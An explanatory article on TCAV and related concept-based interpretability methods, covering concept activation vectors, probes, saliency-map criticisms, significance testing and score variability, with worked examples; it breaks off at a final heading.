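# TCAV and other concept-based explanations: how human concepts are mapped onto a neural network, and what a fixed mapping misses

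## Neural activations, human concepts and the function between them

Concept-based explanations describe what a trained neural network does in terms people already use. For example, an image classifier turns pixel values into a class such as "zebra". Older methods explain that output by identifying pixels, whereas a concept-based explanation refers to stripes. In this literature, a concept is a property people can name or recognise. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) defines it as an attribute of the data that has a human-defined meaning and is not explicit in the raw numbers. Concepts can be everyday, like "striped", or specialised, like "microaneurysm", one of the signs doctors look for when grading diabetic eye disease.

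Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the best-known concept-based method, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. For example, an analyst collects pictures of striped things, finds a direction in the network's activations that represents "striped", and measures whether a small step in that direction raises the network's score for "zebra". Every concept-based method needs a mathematical function that assigns human concepts to the network's activations. Somebody has to choose or fit this function, and many of the disputes in the field are about what it captures.

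### From pixels to a score

A network of this kind is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes on a new list. The numbers a layer produces for one input are its activations. If the input x consists of n numbers (three per pixel for a colour photograph) and layer l has m neurons, the part of the network from the input to layer l is a function, f_l, that turns n numbers into m. In a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position of an image, the activations form a grid with a width, a height and a number of channels. Kim and colleagues flatten this grid into one list.

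A list of m numbers also gives the coordinates of a point in a space with m dimensions. When m = 2, you can draw the point on a sheet of paper. When m = 100,000, nobody can picture the space, but distances, angles and directions are calculated in the same way. A direction in this space specifies the proportions in which all the activations change together.

The rest of the network turns the point f_l(x) into a raw score, called a logit, for each class, and a last step converts the logits of all the classes into probabilities. We write h_{l,k} for the part of the network from layer l to the logit of class k. The zebra logit for a picture x is therefore h_{l,zebra}(f_l(x)) for any layer l.

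The gradient of a function lists how fast the output rises when each input rises a little. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) gives the simple example of f(x) = w1x1 + w2x2, whose gradient is (w1, w2) at every point. A deep network's gradient differs from input to input, so it describes the network's behavior only very close to the given input.

A linear classifier sorts points into two groups by the sign of w · a + b, where a is the point, w is a weight vector and b is a constant. Suppose a layer has two activations, with w = (2, −1) and b = −1. The point (2, 1) scores 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 and is classified as "striped", while the point (0, 1) scores −2 and is not. The boundary is a straight line here and a flat surface in higher dimensions. The vector w is perpendicular to this boundary, and TCAV uses it as the direction of the concept.

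### What a saliency map leaves open

Saliency maps are a popular way to explain image classifiers. The basic version takes the gradient of a class logit with respect to every pixel and displays it as a picture, where the brightest pixels are those where a small change would move the logit most. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented such maps for single images. Later methods average the gradient over noisy copies of the image, sum it along a path from a blank image to the original, or use it to weight the activations of a late layer.

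All of these maps highlight regions without identifying the concepts the network responded to. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, imagine a red sports car that a classifier tags as "positive". The map lights up pixels on the car but doesn't show whether the classifier responded to a car, to something red or to something sporty, so nobody can use it to predict what the classifier will do with a red tomato. *CE-FAM* (2025) makes the same criticism of later refinements, noting that users still have to work out what the highlighted regions mean. Kim and colleagues add that each map covers a single picture. If the ears are brighter in one cat photograph than in another, the maps don't show how much ears matter to the class "cat".

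They also tested whether people can interpret saliency maps correctly. They trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption printed in the image, so that a network could learn to rely on the picture, the caption or both. To find out which it used, they removed the captions and measured accuracy. Fifty online workers then studied saliency maps and rated how much the picture and the caption mattered to the network. The workers correctly judged which mattered more 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. The study covered only two saliency methods and two networks, and the workers saw no TCAV scores, so it is stronger evidence against those maps than for TCAV.

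A more serious criticism is that some maps have little to do with the network. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the top layer and working down, and compared the maps before and after. The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, as they should, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM did not. Guided Backpropagation's maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the test's result depends on the data and the task. On images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed as well. The criticism therefore holds for particular methods under particular conditions. The criticism about vocabulary is more general, because even a perfectly accurate map consists of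 locations.

### Earlier ways of finding concepts in activations

Researchers had meanwhile noticed that properties people recognise often correspond to simple structures inside a model. An early example came from word vectors, the lists of numbers that a model learns for each word from the text around it. *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (2013) reported that each relation between words has a characteristic offset between their vectors. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result very close to the vector for "queen". Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, built a test of nearly 20,000 such questions, including which word relates to "small" as "biggest" relates to "big". One of their models, Skip-gram, answered 55%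 of the questions about meaning and 59% of those about grammar, counting only exact matches. The arithmetic looks more accurate than it is because the search for the nearest word excludes the words in the question, so "king" itself can never be the answer.

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a separate linear classifier on the activations of each layer of an image network to predict the image's class, without changing the network itself. They called these classifiers probes and compared them to thermometers. In ResNet-50, a deep network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% at the last block. Alain and Bengio point out that the labels need not be the network's own classes, so probes can also test for other properties.

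In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) studied single units, each one channel of a convolutional layer. They assembled images labelled for nearly 1,200 concepts, most of them pixel by pixel, and recorded where each unit's activation reached its top 0.5%. A unit's score for a concept is the overlap between that area and the area labelled with the concept, divided by their union, with both summed over the dataset. A unit counts as a detector if it scores above 0.04, a lenient threshold. In one experiment they rotated a layer's activation space at random, so that every new axis mixed all 256 units. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, although the rotated layer carried exactly the same information.

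Kim and colleagues cite this work in support of reading concepts from directions. Its finding that random directions are mostly meaningless doesn't rule this out, because a concept's direction is fitted to examples rather than chosen at random. If a vector w separates the activations a of striped pictures from those of other pictures, then after a rotation Q the vector Qw separates them equally well, because (Qw) · (Qa) = w · a. The separation therefore doesn't depend on the position of the axes. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023), a survey that sorts the literature into methods for single neurons and methods for whole layers, also describes follow-up work in which combinations of filters represented a concept better than one filter did.

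### The concept function

Kim and colleagues describe these efforts as functions between two vector spaces. A network's state, meaning its inputs and activations, belongs to a space E_m, while people work in a space E_h whose dimensions are concepts. An interpretation is a function g from E_m to E_h, and they call it a linear interpretability when g is linear. This is more a picture than a theory, because they describe the concepts behind E_h as an unknown set. In practice an analyst picks a small number p of concepts, and g maps the m activations a of one layer to p numbers. If g is linear, each number is a dot product v_C · a, where v_C is the concept activation vector for concept C. A linear probe is a function of this kind, and so, roughly, is a unit in Network Dissection, whose vector is zero everywhere except at that unit.

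*Concept Gradient* (Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2022) defines a concept more generally, as a function from inputs to numbers that is smooth enough to have a gradient. A linear function of some layer's activations is a special case. Any function g of layer l's activations is also a function of the input, g(f_l(x)), but a function of the input can't always be written as a function of the activations. If layer l produces identical activations for a red ball and a blue ball, no function of those activations, linear or nonlinear, can recover the colour. Alain and Bengio state the general fact in terms of information theory, writing that a layer can lose information about the input but never add any.

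To fix g, an analyst chooses the concepts, the examples that represent them, the layer to read, and the mathematical form of the function. The analyst takes the network as given. If its weights change, the same g may no longer fit. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, that a probe fitted at one stage of training gets worse at another. Once fixed, g returns a value for every input, including inputs unlike any of the examples, so a function fitted to stripes, dots and zigzags will also return three numbers for a photograph of a harbour.

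Kim and colleagues concede at the outset that g may fail to explain some aspects of E_m and cannot cover every human concept in E_h.

For a linear g, the gap on the network's side arises partly because there are far fewer concepts than neurons. Three concept vectors in a layer of 1,000 neurons leave at least 997 independent directions along which the activations can move without changing any of the three concept values, and the zebra logit may well change along some of them. The gap looks wider still if we follow Barez and colleagues, who define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that need not have a natural human description. If networks form concepts without such a description, no list of familiar words will include them.

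On the human side, the gap arises because the list of concepts is incomplete. Bau and colleagues note that a unit will score badly if the concept it matches is missing from their dataset, even if people would understand that concept. A missing concept can also make familiar ones seem to contradict each other. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. The traveller expects that moving towards one pole means moving away from the other. When the traveller dives into the ocean, both distances shrink, which seems impossible without the concept of depth. Parisini and colleagues simulated a flat and a round world 50 times each. A measure that weighted directions by their effect on the prediction distinguished the two worlds, while an ordinary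 comparison of angles did not.

### Concepts by definition and concepts by example

Some concepts can be defined by a formula. Bai and colleagues mention the perimeter and circularity of a cell, for a network that processes microscope images. Circularity is usually 4π times the area divided by the square of the perimeter, so any outline has one correct value, and two biologists who disagree about it can resolve the disagreement by measuring the outline.

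Nobody has a working formula of that kind for "curly". Kim and colleagues define such a concept by collecting example pictures, in this case of curly hairstyles and textures. In some of their experiments, 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough. The method is attractive because users don't have to retrain the network or find labels in its training data, and they can test a concept that nobody had in mind when building the network.

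The drawback is that examples are only what Bai and colleagues call "finite observations from the underlying concept function". Many functions can fit the same thirty pictures but give different answers on a new one. If every striped thing in the set is a garment, the set fits "made of cloth" as well as "striped". The pictures without the concept matter just as much, since a classifier learns only what distinguishes the two groups.

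Defining a concept with a formula mostly shifts this difficulty to a later step. The formula for circularity applies to the image, so connecting it with the network's activations still requires fitting a second function, from activations to circularity. This fitting also needs examples, although the formula can now label every available image correctly.

### Four questions about one zebra

When a network correctly classifies a photograph of a zebra, we can ask whether the concept "striped" is in the picture, whether we can read it from the activations, whether the network uses it, and whether the label "striped" means what the reader of the explanation means by it. People often treat these as one question, but the answers can differ.

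People judge whether a picture shows stripes by looking at it. When a zebra is far enough away, its stripes blur to grey, but a network may still correctly classify it as a zebra.

Probes are used to read a concept from a network's activations. A linear probe tests whether information is easy to extract, so a failed probe does not prove that the information is gone. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion next to a dump of raw digits. The digits contain more information, but only the photograph would warn someone of a lion in time. A successful probe does not prove that the network learned the property, because some properties can be read from activations that no training has shaped. In an untrained network for handwritten digits, with random weights, the early layers alone cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%.

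Suppose a probe finds "striped" in layer l. The rest of the network, h_{l,zebra}, may still identify zebras by the mane and the savannah instead. Lee and colleagues repeat the standard warning that the probe may pick up a mere correlation, because the analyst fits it separately from the network. In language models, the gap between what a probe can recover and what the model uses can be large. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a setting in which a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right answer in 74% of the trials that the model had answered wrongly, against about 2% by chance.

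*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tests what happens when selected features of a language model's activations are switched off before the model answers "true" or "false". The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary of directions. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped the answer substantially more than removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe. Barez and colleagues therefore class concept vectors and probes as correlational evidence until someone changes the activations and observes the output. TCAV partly meets this standard, because a gradient describes how h_{l,k} responds to a small change, but the gradient doesn't show whether a small step along v_C amounts to adding stripes.

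Even a concept that the network uses can have a misleading name. In Bau and colleagues' study, the automatic procedure labelled one unit "crosswalk", while a person labelled it "horizontal lines". The two labels lead to quite different expectations about how the unit will respond to a zebra. Accuracy alone may not be enough to choose between such labels. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) points out that several assignments of concepts can fit the data and the model equally well, and gives an example in which the words of two such assignments have opposite meanings.

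The right meaning of a concept also depends on who is reading the explanation. Marconato and colleagues observe that "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but meaningless to a patient, and that a familiar word may have a different meaning as a label in a ready-made dataset than it has for the user. For example, an annotator may count a tabby cat as striped when the person reading the explanation might not. Someone has to look at the example set to find this difference, because the activations don't show it.

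## How TCAV turns example images into a score

TCAV represents a concept as a direction in one layer's activation space, the simplest kind of concept function, and measures how a class logit changes along that direction. Kim and colleagues designed the method for people with little knowledge of machine learning. The analyst chooses a concept, a class and a layer and supplies example images, and TCAV calculates the score.

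### Fitting the concept vector

To test whether the concept "striped" matters to a network's prediction of "zebra", the analyst collects a set of striped pictures and a set of random ones. The striped pictures may come from an image search or from the labelled collection that Bau and colleagues built for Network Dissection, where a typical concept has about 50 examples (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025, *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*). Random pictures are easier to get, because the analyst can draw as many as needed from the network's training data.

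The analyst runs both sets through the network and records the activations f_l(x) for each picture, which gives two clouds of points in a space of m dimensions. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the clouds with a flat boundary. The original code uses a linear support vector machine by default, and logistic regression is the other common choice. The classifier's weight vector w is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the striped side. Dividing w by its length gives the concept activation vector, v_C. In the earlier example of a layer with two activations, w = (2, −1) has length √5, so v_C is about (0.89, −0.45). There are other ways to compute the vector, and *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reports that taking it from a classifier can distort the TCAV score.

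The classifier usually separates the two sets with 80–95% accuracy, according to *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024). Accuracy is informative only on pictures the classifier has not seen, because in m dimensions a flat boundary can split m + 1 points into any two groups, unless the points lie in a special arrangement. With 100,000 activations per picture, the classifier can therefore split 100 training pictures into two arbitrary groups, and each such split produces a vector.

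### From the vector to a score

The next step uses pictures of the class itself, here zebras. For each zebra picture x, the conceptual sensitivity S is the rate at which the zebra logit rises when the activations move from f_l(x) along v_C:

S(x) = lim (ε→0) [h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + ε v_C) − h_{l,k}(f_l(x))] / ε = ∇h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) · v_C

The gradient ∇h_{l,k} points in the direction in which the logit rises fastest. Li explains in *Detecting Concepts*, a textbook chapter on TCAV, that S is positive when the angle between this gradient and v_C is below 90 degrees and negative when it is above. Suppose the gradient is (1, 0.5) for one zebra and (1, 3) for another. With v_C = (0.89, −0.45), S is about 0.67 for the first and −0.45 for the second, so a small step along v_C raises the logit for the first zebra and lowers it for the second.

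The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's pictures for which S is positive:

TCAV score = (number of x in class k with S(x) > 0) / (number of x in class k)

A score of 0.8 means that a small step along the "striped" vector raises the zebra logit for 80% of the zebra pictures, not that stripes account for 80% of the decision.

The score also doesn't measure how much the stripes already in the picture contribute. Suppose v_C = (1, 0) and the zebra logit equals a1 up to a1 = 1, then stays at 1. If every zebra picture has a1 = 3, the gradient is zero for all of them and the TCAV score is 0. Yet the stripes account for the whole logit, because it would drop from 1 to 0 if a1 fell to 0.

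The published formula uses the gradient of the logit, but the official TCAV code uses the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, according to PyTorch Concepts' *torch_concepts.nn.functional.tcav_score*, a documentation page for a Python library. This loss is a training penalty that falls as the probability of the class rises, and that probability depends on the logits of all the classes. If zebra and horse are the only classes, and a step along v_C raises the zebra logit by 1 and the horse logit by 2, then S is positive by the formula even though the probability of "zebra" falls, so the code and the formula would give opposite signs for the same picture.

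### What counting signs leaves out

The TCAV score depends on the sign of each sensitivity but not its size. For example, if a layer has two activations and the logit is a1 · a2, the gradient of the logit is (a2, a1). With v_C = (1, 0), the sensitivity is S = a2, so the concept's effect depends only on the second activation. Four inputs with a2 = 2, 1, 0.5 and −1 have three positive sensitivities and one negative, so the TCAV score is 0.75. If we change the 2 to 0.001, the concept has almost no effect on the first input, but the score is still 0.75 because S is still positive. Changing 0.001 to −0.001 barely moves the sensitivity but lowers the score to 0.5.

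Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities and that one could use magnitudes instead. *Concept-based Interpretability*, the documentation for the widely used software library Captum, defines one such score as the sum of the positive sensitivities divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the sensitivities. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) proposes a smooth score that replaces each vote of 0 or 1 with Φ(αS), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at S = 0. The constant α sets how steep the curve is. The three scores for the example are as follows.

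| First input's a2 | TCAV score | Magnitude score | Smooth score (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 0.001 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| −0.001 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Schnoor and colleagues also point out that TCAV treats a sensitivity of zero the same as a negative sensitivity. A concept that has no effect on the logit for any input therefore scores 0, as does one that lowers the logit for every input. People usually take 0.5 to mean "no influence".

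Using the sensitivities' magnitudes helps only if they are accurate, and there is some evidence that they aren't. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) trained a network to detect cancer in images of lymph node tissue. They had raised the contrast of the cancerous images so that the network could rely on contrast. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3% and recorded how far the prediction moved. They used TCAV's sensitivities to predict which of two images' predictions would move more, and were right for 45% of pairs at an early layer, slightly worse than guessing, and 70% at a later layer. Their own method, which takes a sizeable step along the vector and recomputes the class probability, was right for 92% of pairs at the early layer.

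Pfau and colleagues conclude that the gradient is a poor approximation even for changes this small. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because both it and the ground truth measure changes in probability. If a network is almost certain about an image, its probability changes little whatever one does, and a method based on probabilities captures this automatically. Still, 45% is a poor result for a quantity meant to describe how strongly a concept affects the network's output for one image.

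### When the logit is linear

In some layers the score can only be 0 or 1. *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any layer from which the logit is a linear function of the activations plus a constant, h_{l,k}(a) = w_k · a + b_k. The gradient is then w_k at every point, so S = w_k · v_C for every input, and the TCAV score is 1 if this number is positive and 0 otherwise. For example, if the logit is 3a1 − 2a2 + 5 and v_C = (1, 0), then S = 3 for every picture and the score is 1. If the logit is 0.001a1 − 2a2 + 5, S is only 0.001, but the score is still 1.

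This case occurs in ResNet, Inception and DenseNet, three widely used families of image networks, where a layer averages the activations over all image positions and a single linear layer then computes the logits. At the averaging layer, one dot product gives the result, so analysts don't need any zebra pictures. Aslam and colleagues use the score at this layer to approximate the scores at the few layers before it. They measure agreement between two layers as 1 minus the average difference between their scores. Agreement mostly stayed above 0.75 up to four layers back, which still allows an average difference of almost a quarter of the full range.

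Published scores at such layers may still lie between 0 and 1, because analysts usually average over many concept vectors. At a linear layer, an average of 0.8 means that w_k · v_C was positive for 80% of the vectors; it doesn't measure differences between zebra images. The official code can also produce intermediate values because it uses the gradient of the loss, not of the logit. Suppose the only classes are zebra, horse and okapi, and a step along v_C raises their logits by 1, 2 and 0. The loss for the zebra class then falls at a rate equal to the probability of "okapi" minus the probability of "horse", which is positive for some images and negative for others.

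Pfau and colleagues found that their own scores, which also count signs, became steadily more extreme towards the output. They attributed this to the rest of the network becoming closer to linear. Kim and colleagues interpreted high scores near the output as indicating more direct influence on the prediction, but some of that pattern may come from this near-linearity alone.

### Relative concept vectors

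Related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have overlapping vectors, so Kim and colleagues suggest comparing them directly. To get a relative concept activation vector, the analyst replaces the random pictures with pictures of one or more other concepts. For example, the classifier might separate striped pictures from a combined set of dotted and meshed ones. Many of the original results, including those for zebras and eye disease, use relative vectors.

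With only two concepts, the vector for "dotted" is the vector for "striped" reversed. Every sensitivity therefore has opposite signs for the two concepts, and the two scores add up to 1 unless some sensitivities are exactly zero. Captum's sample output, for example, shows scores of 0.58 and 0.42. Each score can be calculated from the other, so they are a single finding even though a bar chart makes them look like two.

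A relative score can also be misleading if read as an absolute one. Suppose adding stripes to a picture raises the zebra logit by 1 and adding dots raises it by 3. A step from "dotted" towards "striped" swaps dots for stripes and changes the logit by 1 − 3 = −2. If this holds for every zebra image, "striped" gets a relative score of 0 even though stripes raise the logit. Conversely, if stripes have no effect on the logit and dots lower it, "striped" gets a score of 1.

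### What the significance test shows

Any two sets of pictures yield a vector, so Kim and colleagues added a test to reject meaningless vectors. They fit the vector many times, typically 500, with the same concept pictures but new random pictures each time, and calculate a TCAV score for each run. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5 by more than the spread of the scores would explain. If it does, they consider the concept significantly related to the class.

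Random directions score 0.5 on average, because a random direction is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, and reversing it turns a score of 0.9 into 0.1. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (2023) describes 0.5 as the expected score for random image patches, on the grounds that they raise the prediction for half the images and lower it for the other half. A single random direction may not split the images evenly, and at a linear layer every random vector scores 0 or 1.

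Later analysts usually compare the concept's scores with those from vectors fitted to pairs of random sets. Nicolson and colleagues fit 30 vectors per concept and require a p-value below 0.01. Li recommends at least ten random sets and warns that the t-test assumes, among other things, that the scores follow a normal distribution.

Kim and colleagues also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. They divide by 2, which lowers the usual 5% to 2.5%. That is lenient for an analyst who tries many concepts and layers. Testing three concepts at ten layers takes 30 tests, which would produce 0.75 false alarms on average if none of the concepts had any influence.

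A significant result means that the average score is reliably above or below 0.5 as the random pictures vary, but the effect may still be small. If 500 scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error is 0.1/√500, or about 0.0045, and the average is more than four standard errors from 0.5. The result is highly significant, although the concept raises the logit for barely more than half the pictures. A single run is less reliable than such an average, and Wenkmann and Garreau warn that analysts may get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next.

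A more serious weakness is that the concept pictures stay the same in every run. With the earlier set of striped garments, all 500 vectors point partly towards "made of cloth", so their agreement is not evidence for stripes. The problem also affects sets with no concept at all. Suppose an analyst picks 50 photographs at random and uses them as the concept set in every run. By chance, their average activations differ slightly from those of photographs in general. Each run compares them with a new random set, so all the vectors point partly in the direction of this chance difference. With enough runs, the average score will usually differ significantly from 0.5.

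Pfau and colleagues found a correspondingly high false alarm rate when they tested concepts that seemed unrelated to the class, using colours for "apron" and textures for "great white shark". In GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, TCAV with its t-test reported a significant effect at every layer they tried. They recommend a permutation test, which shuffles the labels of the example pictures, fits a vector to each shuffled set and counts how many of these vectors score at least as far from neutral as the real one. For the shark textures, before any correction for multiple tests, the permutation test lowered the rate of significant results from 100% to 60% with TCAV's sensitivities, and to 13% with their own sensitivities. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether the network ignores colour in aprons and texture in sharks, so some of the apparent false alarms may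 be real effects, but a test that comes out positive every time can't distinguish concepts that matter from those that don't.

The result also applies only to the one trained network. *Can We Trust Concept Based ECG Explanations* reports tests on five networks that detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in electrocardiograms. The networks had the same architecture but were trained from different random starting weights. Of the nine combinations of concept and layer tested, three replicated consistently across the five networks, two were inconclusive and four showed signs of changing direction. Each score may be accurate for its own network, but a claim about how the architecture detects the condition would need evidence from several networks.

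### Stripes, arms and aprons

Kim and colleagues first applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two standard image classifiers. They took concepts from labelled image collections, a set of face photographs and a search engine. None of the concepts was one of the networks' own classes. Some results matched common sense, such as "red" mattering for "fire engine", "Siberian husky" for "dogsled" and "striped" for "zebra".

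The zebra result depends partly on the significance test. At one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" also got a high score for "zebra", but it failed the test and Kim and colleagues discarded it. In all the results that passed, "striped" ranked first. They present this as a success of the test, but apart from the test itself, the only evidence that the "dotted" result was spurious is that zebras have no dots. Li reproduces an example from the official software in which "dotted" again failed but "striped" and "zigzagged" both passed, although zebras don't have zigzags in the usual sense either. The network may respond to high-contrast edges that zigzags and stripes share, or the "zigzagged" vector may partly encode stripes, and the score is consistent with both explanations.

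For "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues collected only 30 pictures of each concept and found that "arms" was more important than the other concepts they tried. Other researchers had earlier generated an image to activate the network's dumbbell response and found an arm in it. This agreement supports TCAV more strongly than a match with common sense would, because few people would have guessed the answer and the earlier result came from a different method.

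TCAV found "female" highly relevant to "apron". It also linked "ping-pong ball" to one of several race concepts, a link that earlier work had found by other means. No one had trained the networks to recognise gender or race. These results are useful warnings for an auditor, but a vector fitted to photographs of women may also encode clothing, hair or indoor settings common in such photographs. To correct the network, someone would need to know which of these it uses.

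### Captions as a test with a known answer

Those examples have no known correct answers. The caption experiment described earlier provides them, because a network's accuracy without captions shows whether it relied on the picture or the caption. Kim and colleagues trained four networks, each on a dataset with a different noise level, which is the chance that a random word replaced the correct caption. With no noise, a network could classify every picture from its caption alone, but with full noise it had to use the picture.

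The TCAV test used one vector fitted to pictures of a class and another fitted to images of captions in which all the other pixels were shuffled. For the cab class, accuracy on images without captions and the picture concept's TCAV score were both high at every noise level. For the cucumber class, both rose with the noise.

Kim and colleagues conclude that TCAV closely matches the ground truth, which they rightly call approximate. They could only compare trends, because accuracy without captions and the fraction of positive sensitivities are on different scales. The concepts were also unusually easy. The picture vector for "cab" came from pictures of cabs, so it pointed towards the class itself, and a step along it would almost certainly raise the cab logit in a network that recognises cabs. The experiment shows that TCAV can distinguish two very different sources of information, which is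 easier than telling stripes from zigzags.

The 50-person study of saliency maps, in which participants did barely better than guessing, used the networks with no noise and with full noise. Each participant judged three classes with two kinds of map. In more than half of the conditions, participants saw no significant difference in importance between picture and caption, or picked the wrong one. Whenever one kind of map conveyed the right answer, the other did not. TCAV gave the right answer for the same networks, but the researchers, not the participants, read its scores.

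### Where the network and the doctor disagreed

The medical experiment used a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced form). Doctors base them on visible signs such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) and scars from laser treatment. Different signs are typical of different grades. Kim and colleagues tested these signs as concepts and discussed the results with one medical expert.

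At level 4, the signs that doctors use had high scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one. At level 1, the microaneurysms that doctors would expect had a fairly high score, but so did a sign typical of level 2, which the paper abbreviates as HMA. The network also often graded level 1 eyes as level 2. The expert said she would like to tell the network to give HMA less weight at level 1.

Kim and colleagues suggest that TCAV could help experts understand and fix such errors, but the score doesn't fully explain this one. A high score for HMA at level 1 means that a step towards HMA raises the level 1 logit, which on its own would make a level 1 grade more likely. The step would change a grade from level 1 to level 2 only if it raised the level 2 logit more, which the level 1 score doesn't measure. Nobody changed the network to give HMA less weight, so it is unknown whether the expert's remedy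 would have reduced the errors.

### Evidence about the vector itself

All these results depend on both the vector and the network's response to it. A high score for "striped" is informative only if v_C represents stripes. Kim and colleagues checked separately, in several ways, whether the vector represented its concept.

Kim et al. measured how accurately the classifiers sorted new pictures. Colours were easy to separate at every layer, while accuracy for objects and people rose towards the output. Like the results from Alain and Bengio's probes, this shows that information correlated with the concept is available in the layer. The TCAV score doesn't take this accuracy into account. A classifier that sorts only 55% of new pictures correctly still produces a vector and a score, so analysts need to report the accuracy alongside the score.

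They also generated images from vectors, starting with a random image and adjusting its pixels so that the activations moved as far as possible along the vector. The images for "knitted texture", "corgi" and "Siberian husky" are recognisable as those things, which suggests that each vector contains the concept. They are weaker evidence that the vector contains nothing else, because viewers who know the label will tend to look for it. Nicolson and colleagues point out more generally that people who name a vector after its example set assume that the name fully describes what the vector encodes, but a vector called "striped" might also encode "red".

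Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on adversarial images, which are altered to fool a network. They made a network classify near-random noise as a zebra with 100% confidence, and an ordinary picture of something else as a zebra with 99% confidence. The TCAV scores for these images had a different distribution from those for real zebras, so the scores reflect more than the network's final answer. However, the experiment covered only two kinds of altered image, both made with the same attack method.

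None of these checks directly tests whether a step along v_C is equivalent to adding the concept to an image. One way to test this would be to paint stripes on a picture of a plain horse and see whether its activations move along v_C. Kim and colleagues' experiments don't include such a comparison, so they don't show whether adding stripes moves the activations in the same direction that best separates striped pictures from others.

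To check a concept vector, Kim and colleagues sorted pictures by how closely their activations aligned with it. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, and when they sorted neckties by a vector for "model women", the top three showed women wearing neckties. They present the sorting as confirmation that the vectors reflect the intended concepts, and as a way to find biases in the example pictures. But pinstripes are not part of the meaning of "CEO", and probably rank high because the executives in the example pictures wore suits. Sorting can expose such an association only if the pictures being sorted include it, so sorting pictures of stripes will not show whether the "CEO" vector also encodes grey hair.

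## How much the score changes from one run to the next

With the same network, striped pictures and zebra pictures, TCAV can give a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, mainly because each run uses new random pictures. The classifier is trained to separate the striped pictures from the random ones, so its boundary tilts a little when the random ones change. The default classifier also adds some randomness, because the software fits it with a procedure that processes the pictures in random order.

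Kim and colleagues average many runs for this reason, but they give no rule for how many runs to do or how many random pictures each should use. Wenkmann and Garreau worked out how the variation depends on both numbers.

### How fast the vector settles

The simplest concept vector, the difference of means, is the average of the activations for the concept pictures minus the average for the random ones. Wenkmann and Garreau keep the concept pictures fixed, so all the variation between runs comes from the average over the N random pictures. The variance of that average is the variance for a single picture divided by N. They measure the vector's variability by summing the variances of its entries, so it also falls as 1/N.

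A vector from logistic regression has no such simple formula, so Wenkmann and Garreau prove a limit theorem for it. As N grows and the number of concept pictures stays the same, the vector's deviations from its limit approach a normal distribution whose variance falls as 1/N. The theorem has four assumptions:

- In every direction from the average concept picture, some of the random pictures' activations lie a little way out.
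- The classifier's constant term falls at a rate that offsets the growing majority of random pictures.
- The weight vector approaches a single limit.
- Very large activations are rare, which is true of any network whose activations are bounded.

The third assumption does much of the work, since it already says that the vector settles. The theorem adds how fast.

They tested the result on photographs, census records, film reviews, and images paired with text. For the census records, a small network predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the concepts were "male" and "female". They varied N from 10 to 300, fitted 50 vectors at each value and repeated the whole procedure ten times. They conclude that variability falls roughly as 1/N for every data type and every way of computing the vector.

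Their fitted curves show large differences between the methods, however. Each curve has the form a/N + b, where b is the variability that remains however many random pictures the analyst adds. For one layer of ResNet-50, the curves give these values:

| Method | Fitted curve | N = 10 | N = 300 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 7.24/N + 0.011 | 0.73 | 0.035 | 21-fold |
| Logistic regression | 7.71/N + 0.100 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 7-fold |
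| Support vector machine | 3.01/N + 0.488 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 1.6-fold |

A pure 1/N law would give a 30-fold reduction. The difference of means comes close to that, but the support vector machine, the default in the original code, hardly improves. This may be because its training order is random, which causes variation that extra pictures do not remove.

### A vote that stays random

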